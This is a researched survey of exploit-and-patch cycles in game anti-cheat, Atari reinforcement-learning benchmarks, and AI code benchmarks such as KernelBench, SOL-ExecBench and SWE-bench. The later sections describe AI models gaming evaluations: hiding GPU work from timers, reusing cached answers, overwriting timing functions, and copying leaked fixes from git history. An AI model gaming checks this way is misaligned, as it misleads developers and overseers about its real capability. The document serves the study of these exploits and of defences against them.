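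Many people still buy cheats. Collins and colleagues used web traffic and a standard estimate of how many visitors buy to calculate that 80 cheat sites together had 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and revenue of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. The real numbers may be higher, because court records showed that one site had sold 5,848 cheats for the game Destiny 2 in 19 months, while the same method gave at most 3,699.

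The downtime records also give a rare measurement of how long a patch works. After one update to the game The Finals, half of the tracked cheats went offline within a day. Another update a few days later took five offline for two to seven days.

### What happened when updates stopped

Riot normally releases new cheat detectors constantly, but it freezes its software over the winter holidays. During the break at the end of 2024, cheating rose in several regions, and in Brazil the share of ranked Valorant games with a cheater briefly reached 10%. Koskinas reported that the share fell below 1% worldwide once updates resumed.

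At a rate of 1%, someone who plays 100 games has about a 63% chance of meeting at least one cheater. At 10%, the chance is about the same after only ten games. These rates cover only the cheaters Riot identifies, but the way they rose and fell suggests that keeping the rate low takes constant patching. Something similar happened in Call of Duty in the season after Black Ops 6 came out in 2024, when an outage disabled its anti-cheat system. Windows Central's *Activision's Team RICOCHET shares more anti-cheat data from Black Ops 7's beta* reports that the game never seemed to recover fully, though it bases this on players' complaints.

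Under the counting rule from the earlier cases, Valorant has had at least seven rounds.

| Date of patch | Exploit | Riot's response |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | Flaws in old versions of Windows | Made suspicious players update |
| By 2024 | Cheats that load before Windows | Made suspicious players turn on start-up checks |
| June 2024 | Mouse disguised as a console controller | Detectors built from staff's own cheating |
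| January 2025 | Screen-reading cheats in Brazil | New detectors after the holiday freeze |
| December 2025 | DMA cards that use the motherboard flaw | Made some players update their firmware |
| May 2026 | Costly DMA hardware | An update that stops it working |
| September 2026 | Better players raising other people's ranks | A detector for shared accounts |

The total leaves out the routine detectors, because Riot doesn't publish them. In Vanguard's first four years, Riot banned more than 3.6 million accounts for cheating. Several of those accounts may belong to the same person, because Valorant is free and a banned player can open another account. South Korea requires a national identity number for gaming, so bans there keep cheaters out for longer.

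### Cheats that only read the screen

The cheats that spread in Brazil were "pixelbots", which examine the picture on the screen, find an opponent's outline and move the mouse towards it, all without accessing the game's memory. A related kind, the triggerbot, fires when an opponent is in the player's sights. techyes' *Valorant is winning the war against pc gaming cheaters* (2024) quotes Koskinas as saying that triggerbots make up about 80% of the cheats in Valorant.

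A start-up check can't block the information pixelbots use, because the game has to show it to the player. But pixelbots get only what is on the screen, so they can't reveal someone behind a wall. Vanguard's earlier patches have therefore pushed many cheaters towards a weaker exploit. Riot can still look for the false mouse movements, and Koskinas considers most pixelbots easy to detect. Pixelbots are also cheap, so the average price of a cheat could fall even though cheats that read memory had become harder to make.

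### What honest players pay

About 4% of Valorant's cheating bans are later reversed because someone had stolen the account. In those cases the detector was usually right about the cheating, but the ban penalized the account's owner. Riot does not say how often its detector mistakes honest play for cheating. In October 2026 a player claimed that a second-hand processor had come with a ban. Litchfield (2026), in *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU*, reports that the head of Riot's anti-cheat team disputed parts of the story, including the claim that the ban had spread to the player's other components.

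Start-up checks can also fail on an honest player's computer. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) acknowledges that faulty hardware or firmware causes some failures and says the company reports these faults to manufacturers. Since June 2026, players who fail, and friends who join them, have been limited to one selection of matches in Black Ops 7 and a casual mode in Warzone. Riot warns that it may restrict players it doesn't suspect of cheating because their computers are set up too much like a cheater's.

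Privacy was the main objection to Vanguard in 2020, because its driver ran even when nobody was playing. The 2025 review likens such drivers' access to that of a rootkit, malware that hides deep in the operating system. Riot responded by making Vanguard more visible and easier to turn off, but Valorant still required it. According to Windows Central, Activision says its start-up checks report only a pass or a fail and give it no access to passwords or other sensitive data. This assurance does not cover Ricochet's kernel driver.

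Deep access also carries a security risk. A faulty driver can crash the whole computer. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) showed that Vanguard disables part of Windows' protection against kernel tampering so that it can set traps for cheats there. The paper still concluded that a computer is never as safe as when its user is playing Fortnite or Valorant, because anti-cheat systems include some of the best defences in use. When Vanguard came to League of Legends in 2024, some players had trouble starting their computers. Riot said it had not confirmed any case of Vanguard permanently disabling hardware, and PC Gamer traced one kind of failure to a settings change that certain Windows installations could not handle.

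In June 2026 Riot stopped requiring Vanguard to run from start-up, but only on computers with Windows 11's latest security features (Tom's Hardware, *Riot Vanguard finally drops its controversial always-on requirement for anti-cheat*). Windows can now record which drivers have run while Vanguard is off. About 35% of players qualified automatically, according to TweakTown's *Vanguard no longer has to run at startup*. The rest have to change their settings, and in some cases their hardware, or leave Vanguard running.

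In June 2026, Valve began selling the Steam Machine, a gaming computer that uses Linux instead of Windows. It can't run Valorant, Call of Duty or Battlefield because of their kernel anti-cheat systems. In *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil*, Homola (2026) argues that game studios have built a wall around Windows for Microsoft, which suits the company very well.

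## Atari test environments and the exploit of predictable games

Game companies struggle with cheats partly because the game runs on the cheater's own computer. AI researchers who use games as tests control the game, the machine and usually the player, but one of their most popular tests, based on Atari games, still had an exploit for several years until a simple patch largely closed it.

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare and three colleagues introduced in 2013, lets learning programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. It runs each game in an emulator, software that imitates the console. The program usually receives only the screen image as input, chooses one of 18 joystick actions at a time, and gets the game's points as its reward. According to *OCAtari* (2023), these games became the most common environments for testing reinforcement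 learning. The score is the metric for general competence, the ability of a single method to learn to make good decisions in many different games.

### Why memorised button presses scored well

The emulator starts a game in the same state every time, and the same actions always lead to the same result. A program can therefore find a good sequence of button presses by trial and error and replay it without using any information from the screen.

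Human players could rarely exploit this predictability. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that Atari programmers commonly drew "random" numbers from a fixed list and advanced one step through it each frame, even during the title screen. People waited a slightly different time before starting each game, so their games differed, but a program can start on the same frame every time.

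In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues measured the problem with a deliberately crude program called the Brute. It records the action sequences it has tried and their scores, follows the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action to find a better one. In a 2015 comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

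### Random starts

The first patches varied the start of the game. In 2015 the developers of the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learned many Atari games from the screen, began its games with a random number of idle moves, up to 30. The same year another group started its test games from positions that a human player had reached.

Machado and colleagues object that the game is still fully predictable after either kind of start, so programs like the Brute continue to do well. With up to 30 idle moves there are only 31 possible starts, and a program can memorise a sequence for each. Human starts also make scores hard to compare. For example, a program that joins a game of Pong late can't earn the full 21 points.

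Hausknecht and Stone had more success with idle starts. They tested two programs on 61 games, one evolved on fully predictable games and the other evolved with 0.5% of its actions chosen at random. Starting with up to 499 idle moves changed the first program's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But the first program had never practised with varied starts, whereas the Brute can learn a sequence for each one. The idle moves also greatly lowered the scores of the second program, which did not depend on memorisation.

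Random actions during play derailed the memorising program even at a rate of 0.5%. But a single wrong move can be fatal in some games, such as Q\*bert, where the player can fall off a pyramid. Hausknecht and Stone got the best results by sometimes repeating the program's last action, which did the most damage to the memorising program and the least to the other one.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues built this idea into a new version of the ALE in 2017 and called it sticky actions. On every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the program's new action and repeating the previous one. They trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions, and averaged the scores from the last 100 games of training.

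| Game | Brute, predictable | Brute, sticky | DQN, predictable | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by 62% in Beam Rider and by at least 87% in the other games. DQN's score fell by 11% in Asterix and changed by no more than 3% in the other games. Machado and colleagues published no such scores for idle or human starts, so the evidence against those patches is weaker than the evidence for sticky actions.

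The Brute did so badly because a long fixed sequence of actions rarely runs as planned. Each action has a 75% chance of taking effect on time, so if every action differs from the one before it, a sequence of *n* actions runs exactly as planned with probability 0.75ⁿ. That is 42% for three actions, about 0.32% (once in 315 attempts) for 20, and about 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ (once in three trillion attempts) for 100.

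Real sequences last longer than this, because a repeat makes no difference when the program was going to press the same button anyway. A sequence of 100 actions with only 20 changes of button therefore also has a 0.3% chance of running exactly as planned. A small slip may also be harmless, but once a slip puts the player or an enemy in a different place, the remaining button presses may no longer fit the situation.

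A program that responds to what is on the screen can adjust when its actions are delayed. If it keeps sending the new action, the average delay is 0.25/0.75, or a third of a frame, which is about six milliseconds at 60 frames per second. The games' designers also had to allow for people pressing buttons slightly early or late.

Sticky actions are a structural patch because they remove the predictability that all memorised sequences need, rather than trying to detect the sequences. The program can't restore that predictability, whereas a game cheat can evade anti-cheat software by loading before it or moving to other hardware.

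### Costs of the patch

Sticky actions also unintentionally lowered the scores of an older learning method that relies on hand-designed descriptions of the screen. Machado and colleagues found that its scores fell by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. However, they found that this method and DQN scored lower than in earlier publications in only three of 60 games: Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

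Sticky actions, which randomly repeat a program's previous action, can hinder curiosity-driven programs more than others. These programs earn an internal reward for events they fail to predict, and the random repeats are always unpredictable. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested one such program, BYOL-Explore, on Montezuma's Revenge. With sticky actions and curiosity as its only reward, the program stopped making progress almost immediately. A modified version overcame this problem and explored most of the game's rooms.

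*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) retested Rainbow, a successor to DQN, under all the rules that Machado and colleagues had recommended. Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%. Sticky actions may account for only part of the fall, because the rules also made all 18 actions available in every game and stopped treating a lost life as the end of a training game.

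### Go-Explore and predictable training

In 2018, researchers at Uber AI Labs announced record scores on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Their method, Go-Explore, reopened the question of whether programs should be allowed to exploit a game's predictability.

Go-Explore repeatedly picks a saved situation from earlier play, restores the emulator to that exact state, tries random actions from there and saves any new situations it reaches. This produces a memorised sequence of actions, much as the Brute does. A second stage trains a neural network to match the sequence's score despite random disturbances. Training starts near the end of the recorded game and moves the starting point back each time the network does well enough.

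The first announcement tested the network only with idle starts, so it could still have been relying on memorised moves. For *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) trained and tested the network again with sticky actions as well. It averaged 43,763 points without any game-specific information, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version, in which the networks averaged 43,791 points under sticky actions. The memorised sequences they had started from averaged only 24,758 in the predictable game, so the networks had clearly learned more than a list of button presses.

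Researchers still disagreed about whether a program should be allowed to train in a predictable game. Ecoffet and colleagues argued that it should, because engineers often train robots in simulators and care only whether the finished robot is reliable. Toromanoff and colleagues preferred to keep conditions the same in training and testing, which they considered closer to realistic tasks.

The 2020 paper describes a risk of predictable training. A robot trying to cross a busy road may find a lucky route through the traffic and discard the longer route over a bridge. The traffic will be different next time, and there may be no reliable way to cross the road directly.

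The same paper introduced a version of Go-Explore that learns to return to earlier situations by playing, instead of restoring them, and that trains with sticky actions throughout. It averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, where no earlier method tested with sticky actions had scored above zero. But the researchers had specified which features of the game it should track, such as the player's room and position, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of programs that received only the screen image.

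The counting rule used in the earlier cases gives four rounds of patches against memorisation in about three years: idle starts and human starts in 2015, random variation in how long each action lasts in 2016, and sticky actions in 2017. These were partly competing proposals from different groups rather than successive responses to new exploits. The final patch was also optional. Ecoffet and colleagues noted in 2020 that many recent papers still used idle starts, including the one on Agent57, a program that had just beaten the standard human score on all 57 games in a common test set.

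### Flaws in the games' own scoring

Sticky actions make a program's button presses less reliable, but they don't change what earns points in the game. Machado and colleagues warn that a program can collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what a person would consider the goal of the game.

Go-Explore found a higher-scoring loop in Montezuma's Revenge. A certain series of actions keeps the player in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 exploration runs that completed the first level, the highest-scoring sequence used this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed those sequences before training the network. This was a detector patch for a single bug, and it counts as a fifth round of patching for the ALE.

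Time limits caused another problem. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good program never dies, so its score depends mostly on how long it may play. A 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit, and researchers had used both. Toromanoff and colleagues wanted to remove the limit, but some games then got stuck and never ended, so they stopped a game after five minutes without reward, or after 100 hours in any case. The five-minute rule catches stuck games but not a program that keeps scoring in a loop.

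### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, so a program can score highly within the rules without doing what the designers wanted. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, a program circled a lagoon hitting targets that kept reappearing, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has a bug or lacks a necessary restriction. Designers generally fix the first kind by changing the reward and the second by changing the environment.

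Memorisation fits the second kind, as does the KernelBench timer that submitted code could overwrite. The treasure room is harder to classify, because the bug is in the game but the program uses it to collect ordinary points.

Dharna and colleagues also describe a case from simulated physics that needed both kinds of fix. In a 2020 experiment, Baker and colleagues trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks, ramps and walls. The first version of the playground had no boundary. The hiders, who had a head start, learned to pick up a wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Baker and colleagues then put walls around the playground and penalized players for leaving it.

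The hiders stopped running away, and both teams began to develop the kinds of strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to climb over walls.

Then the programs found bugs in the physics. Seekers could climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The boundary had stopped players from running away, but it did not prevent box surfing, and it gave hiders a way to remove the ramps.

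## KernelBench and the timing of AI-written GPU code

AI models have repeatedly faked the speed of their code on KernelBench, the benchmark whose timer a submission could overwrite. They did this even though code takes real time to run on a real processor, which should make its speed hard to fake. The hide-and-seek teams, by contrast, could exploit faulty physics because their world was a simulation.

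*KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, tests how well an AI can write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). Neural networks do their calculations in GPU kernels, so faster kernels save money and electricity. The 250 tasks range from single operations, such as matrix multiplication, to whole neural networks. Each task includes a reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and the AI has to write a faster replacement.

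The benchmark runs both programs on five sets of random inputs. If their outputs match closely enough every time, the score is the reference program's running time divided by the replacement's. This speed-up is the metric, and the target is a program that really does the same calculation faster.

### Fooling the correctness check and the timer

Rounding makes exact comparison impractical because doing the same calculation in a different order gives slightly different results. KernelBench therefore accepted outputs within 0.01 of the right value, plus 1% of that value. This was too generous for some tasks. One task, reprinted in *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), applies softmax to rows of 16,384 random numbers. Softmax turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1, so their average is about 0.00006 and the largest is usually a few thousandths. The output of a program that returned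 only zeros would therefore be within the tolerance.

A submission can also return the right answer from memory instead of calculating it. The benchmark runs the reference program, which leaves its output in the GPU's memory. If the benchmark then releases that memory, the submission may receive the same block for its own output. If it writes nothing there, it still appears to have calculated the right answer.

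Testing on more random inputs doesn't stop this exploit, because the reference program supplies a fresh answer each time. It does help catch ordinary errors. A fault that affects one input in 100 has a 95% chance of going undetected in five trials, but only about a 0.004% chance in 1,000. Li and colleagues used 1,000 because they had found that five were too few.

The timer can be fooled because the main processor doesn't wait for the GPU to finish. It puts jobs in a queue, called a stream, and carries on. A timer therefore has to wait until the GPU has finished, but a GPU can have several streams. If a submission puts its work in a stream that the timer doesn't check, the timer stops while the GPU is still calculating. Li and colleagues' model learned to do this during training, and its programs appeared to run 18 times faster although their real speed had not changed.

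### Sakana's claim and the first revision

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system's kernels matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52x on those tasks. They also reported speed-ups of 50x or more for a few operations.

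Outsiders soon found that some of the results were false. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a news report reposted by Kowatek. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed out that Sakana's own code ran the timing test twice and got very different results, which should have made the company suspicious. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", as quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In some cases, the exploit let the system avoid the correctness check.

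Sakana's system used existing language models to write many kernels, kept those that passed, and showed the models up to five earlier successes as examples for the next attempt. Sakana had not trained a model on the false scores, but a kernel with a false score could become an example for later attempts. According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia article, Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results showed a real improvement of 10% to 100%. That range includes the median in the original report but is far below the speed-ups of 50 times or more.

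Researchers who trained models on KernelBench had to patch the reward. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, found that a small model often copied the PyTorch reference or included it as a fallback in case its own kernel failed. The tasks were too hard for this model, so the cheating answers were probably the only ones that earned a reward, and training reinforced them. A more capable model replaced only the easy operations and left the slow ones to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in functions. On average, the best of 16 attempts by the final model ran 1.10 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with 0.53 times for the untrained version.

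KernelBench's developers published version 0.1 on 21 July 2025, according to Awesome Papers' *KernelBench* listing. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that dozens of the original tasks had taken only microseconds. On tasks that short, the time needed to start a kernel hid differences in calculation speed. If starting takes 10 microseconds and calculating takes 3, a kernel that calculates three times as fast reduces the total from 13 microseconds to 11, only an 18% speedup. The developers enlarged the tasks until each took between 1 and 15 milliseconds, which made one of them about 530 times longer.

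The developers also repaired tasks that required little or no calculation. Some had always produced the same constant, so a program could return it without doing the intended work. When METR ran the benchmark earlier that year, it removed 43 tasks for faults such as outputs smaller than the tolerance. The developers kept and repaired most faulty tasks, but left some unusual ones unchanged because real neural networks use similar operations.

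Version 0.1 came with a list of common exploits, including reused memory, work hidden from the timer, and kernels that the program defines but never calls. The developers warned that "even when we patch known exploits, new ones emerge, often even harder to detect," and advised users to inspect high-scoring programs by hand.

### Tests, a speed warning and a code checker

Around December 2025 the developers added three test programs that cheat in ways they had seen language models use. One reuses the reference program's answer. Another changes the inputs to zeros, so that the reference program also produces zeros and the two outputs match. The third hides its work in a separate stream. The developers can run these programs after every change to the benchmark to check that it still catches them. The date is an estimate based on KernelBench's *Evaluation* guide, which came with the tests and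 links to a blog post from that month.

The benchmark has to reject the first two programs as incorrect, but it only has to give a warning for the third. By default, it now flags any program that appears more than ten times as fast as the reference. The warning doesn't correct the time or reject the program, and a false ninefold speed-up doesn't trigger it.

The warning also applies to legitimate speed-ups. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. The reference program carries out the full multiplication, zeros included, but a kernel can get the same result by multiplying each row by a single number. Several models found this shortcut when KernelBench first came out and made the task more than 12 times as fast. Li and colleagues' model made it 64 times as fast.

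On 6 January 2026 the developers added a checker that searches a submission's code for suspicious patterns, such as calls to PyTorch's own operations. *Static Kernel Code Checker* (simonguozirui, 2025) took some of its rules from Baronio and colleagues and others from a blog post by Li's team. The checker is a detector patch, and its author called the list "by no means complete". Users can turn the checks on or off, because people who want the fastest program often have good reason to leave some operations to PyTorch. Banning those operations makes more sense in a test of whether an AI can write kernels itself.

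A checker that only reads code can't tell whether a kernel contributes to the result. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six kinds of exploit during training, including kernels that never ran and kernels whose results the program discarded. One reviewer of KernelBench's checker suggested measuring whether the kernel ran and took up most of the running time.

The counting rule gives at least five rounds for KernelBench's own developers.

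| Date of patch | Exploit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | Reusing the reference program's answer | The correctness check must reject a test program that does this |
| Around December 2025 | Changing the inputs | The correctness check must reject a test program that does this |
| Around December 2025 | Hiding work from the timer | Warning above a speed-up of ten |
| January 2026 | Calling PyTorch instead of writing a kernel | Optional code checker |
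| January 2026 | Calculating with less precise numbers | Optional code checker |

The total excludes version 0.1's changes to the tasks, which were mostly general repairs, and patches by other groups. One of those patches came from the company Wafer, whose agent wrote a kernel that appeared to run 104 times as fast as PyTorch. According to Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), the kernel was reading meaningless data and passed the company's checks until Wafer added a determinism check, which requires the same input to always give the same output.

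The problem of reused memory also has a structural patch. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) keeps the reference program's output in memory until the comparison is over, so the submission cannot receive that block. Zhong and colleagues have since automated the hardening of KernelBench tasks.

### The physical limit of a matrix multiplication

Version 0.1 also introduced a check that does not depend on knowing how a program cheats. It relies on the limits on how many operations a GPU can perform per second and how fast it can move data to and from its memory. The developers illustrated this with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

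Each entry of the result takes about 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions. There are 4,096² entries, so the whole calculation takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second on numbers stored in a 16-bit format, so the calculation takes at least about 0.138 milliseconds.

The GPU also has to read both matrices and write the result. Each number takes two bytes, so the three matrices take up 3 × 4,096² × 2, or about 100 million, bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, moving them takes about 0.03 milliseconds. The GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the limit is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish faster, the measurement, the output or an assumption behind the limit is wrong.

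The check needs no list of exploits because it looks only for impossibly short reported times, which can occur whether a program overwrites the timer, hides its work in another stream or skips the calculation. It also limits what an undetected exploit can gain. If the reference program takes 0.20 milliseconds and the limit is 0.138 milliseconds, the largest false speed-up that can pass is 0.20/0.138, or about 1.45.

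Anything less extreme gets through. A program passes if it takes 0.20 milliseconds but is timed at 0.15. A program that calls an existing PyTorch function also passes, because its measured time is accurate even though the AI didn't write the kernel. Saved answers are also hard to catch in simple operations. An operation that changes each number separately has to read one array and write another, and copying a saved answer moves the same amount of data, so the limit can't distinguish between the two.

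The limit can also be wrong. In the diagonal case, the shortcut needs only about 17 million multiplications. Reading one matrix and writing the result takes about 0.02 milliseconds on the same GPU, a seventh of the limit for a full multiplication. A legitimate kernel that uses the shortcut would fail a check based on the full calculation.

When KernelBench's developers added the speed warning, they had not built a separate limit for each task into the software, so they used the threshold of ten as a stopgap.

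### Rejected programs on SOL-ExecBench

In 2026 NVIDIA released a benchmark that makes the physical limit part of the score. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 tasks from 124 AI models and calculated the shortest possible time for each. ("SOL" stands for "speed of light", engineers' name for this limit.) The score is

S = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

where T is the program's time, B is the time of an already optimised program and L is the limit. Matching the optimised program gives 0.5, and reaching the limit gives 1. If L is 50 microseconds and B is 100, a program that takes 75 scores 50/(25 + 50), or 0.67. A time below L triggers an inspection instead of a higher score. Facebook's ranking scores had no such ceiling.

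Lin and colleagues had an AI agent write programs for all the tasks. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking.

| Exploit | Rejected submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work in another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving an answer and reusing it while the timer runs | 67 | 1.6% |
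| Other exploits | 29 | 0.7% |

Whether the most common exploit, using less precise numbers, should count as an exploit depends partly on the definition. KernelBench deliberately set a generous tolerance to allow it, and Lin and colleagues still allow it in some tasks if the output is accurate enough. Excluding this category lowers the rejection rate to about 8%.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a much broader definition and gets a much higher rate. It counts any change that raises the agent's score on visible tests without improving performance on hidden ones, so it includes overfitting as well as deliberate tricks. In its experiments, 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench met this definition. Across KernelBench and a second benchmark, the share rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. This rise may have come from longer searches alone, without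 any change to the agents' parameters.

Some of the exploits on SOL-ExecBench were subtler than those on the 2025 list. One program recorded its GPU jobs for replay. It did the calculation while recording and passed the correctness check, but the recording was empty, so the timed replays took almost no time. Other submissions disguised compiled code as text, so nobody could review it.

Lin and colleagues responded with several defences. Before each timed run, their software clears the GPU's fast memory and moves the inputs to a new address, so a program can't use the old address to look up a saved answer. It also checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions, and a language model reads all submissions before they run. People review any program that is about to become the new standard for comparison, because new exploits still appear.

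The software also bans multiple streams. This structural patch closes the exploit that KernelBench only warns about, but it also prevents legitimate programs from using streams to do several jobs at once. Lin and colleagues accept this limit because large calculations usually gain little from multiple streams.

The 14.5% figure includes only exploits that the defences caught. It also comes from one agent system, so other agents may cheat more or less often.

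### KernelGuard in live competitions

In public competitions, people and their AI agents can react to each new defence. *KernelBot* describes a platform where participants compete to write the fastest GPU code. Its evaluation code is public, so they can look for weaknesses in advance. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues added a defence called KernelGuard to three KernelBot competitions, all for AMD's GPUs. Fixed rules detect known exploits, a physical limit catches impossible times, and a language model checks submissions for anything else. When the language model flags an exploit with high confidence, KernelGuard turns the finding into another fixed rule, which takes less computation to apply.

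Before KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacked. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. At the earlier rate, about 1,414 of the later submissions would have been hacked. The whole period lasted 32 days.

The fall is too large to be due to chance, but other changes over the same period could explain it. Participants may have spent the first weeks trying tricks and the last weeks refining legitimate programs. A single agent can also make thousands of submissions, so the rate could have fallen because a few prolific cheaters left. AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* describes a contest in March 2026, probably the same one, with three kernels and a prize pool of $1.1 million. Only the top ten teams could advance to the finals, so teams that had fallen too far behind had a reason to stop.

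The comparison also can't show whether participants cheated less or hid their exploits better. If they learned to get past KernelGuard, its count of hacked submissions would fall just as it would if they had stopped cheating. Switching the defence on in one competition at a time would help with the first problem, and having experts inspect a random sample of accepted programs would help with this one. The sample would have to be large, because finding no exploits in 1,000 programs would still be consistent with a true rate of about 0.3%, nearly as high as the rate KernelGuard reported.

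Later projects have added more defences. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another type of AI processor, included protection against reward hacking in its specification from the start. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists the safeguards of kernel-writing systems as of 9 November 2026. One system, tested on SOL-ExecBench, used a detector that its developers kept revising, together with strict audits and reviews by both people and AI. Another relied on people to enforce its rules against cheating.

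## SWE-bench and its successors as tests of AI bug fixing

On KernelBench, models earned false credit mainly for programs that were slower than they looked. SWE-bench tests whether AI models can fix bugs in real software, and there they have often submitted working fixes that somebody else wrote. The bugs come from public projects whose programmers fixed them long ago, and those fixes are still online.

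### How a repaired bug becomes a test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a GitHub issue, a user's report of a problem, that has already been resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem.

The grader then runs two sets of tests on the changed code, according to the research group Epoch AI. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set already passed on the old code and should still pass, which catches fixes that break something else. The model is not shown either set and gets credit only if every test passes.

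One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, which accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Django's programmers fixed this by changing the end of the pattern that describes a valid username. A hidden test can submit a username that ends in a line break and check that Django rejects it.

The share of tasks a model passes is meant to measure its ability to repair software. Exploits make this score too high, and faulty tests that reject correct fixes make it too low.

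The first big revision dealt with faulty tests. In August 2024 OpenAI released a subset of the benchmark that people had checked, announced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for vague issues, tests that demanded too much, and software set-ups in which tests failed for no good reason, all of which could make a model look worse than it was. OpenAI kept 500 of the tasks.

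Tests can also be too weak. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that the projects' own tests often passed fixes that had not resolved the issue.

### Answers in the code's history

Programmers track changes with git, which stores every saved version of a project. SWE-bench's task environments contained a project's files as they were before the bug was fixed, and its git records. In 2025 users noticed that these records also included later versions, so a model could list them with a single command, find the one that fixed the bug and copy the fix.

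SWE-bench's developers had written code to remove the later versions and believed it worked. They said the leak seemed to affect only recent models, which was partly why nobody had noticed it earlier.

At that point the exploit was still rare in ordinary testing. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its records of 498 tasks from the Verified set. Claude Opus 4 had sometimes looked at later versions of a project, but never at the actual repair. OpenAI's o3 had looked up newer code online to solve two tasks, and its o4-mini had passed five with fixes that would clearly fail in real use.

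The leak mattered more in training, where a copied repair earns the same reward as an original one. The Chinese company Xiaomi found it while developing its MiMo-V2-Flash model. In a reinforcement learning experiment on a different model, Qwen3-32B, its engineers left the later versions in place and counted commands typical of searching them, such as "git log --all". The model used these commands increasingly often as training went on. This rise would be expected if the searches were earning rewards, although the count doesn't show whether any copying succeeded, and programmers also have honest reasons to read a project's history. Xiaomi then removed the later versions from its own training environments and repeatedly checked that its model was not cheating.

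SWE-bench's developers also removed the later versions from their environments, and cleaned them further in early 2026. This structural patch protects only people who download the new environments. Jain writes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the coding-tool company Cursor was still using older copies in 2026.

### The end of Verified as a frontier test

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these tasks, even though three engineers had approved each one in 2024.

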